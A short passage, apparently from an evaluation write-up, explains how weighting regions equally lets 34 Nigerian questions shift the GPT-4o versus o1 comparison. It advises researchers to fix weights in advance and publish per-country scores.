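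The change comes entirely from the 34 Nigerian questions that represent West Africa, on which GPT-4o did much better than o1. They make up 2% of the questions but carry 7% of the weight in the regional average. Without West Africa, both models average 61.2%.

If every question counts equally, the score depends most on places with many questions that passed the vote, while counting every region equally gives a few Nigerian questions a lot of influence. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results and publish the score for each country so that others can try different weights.
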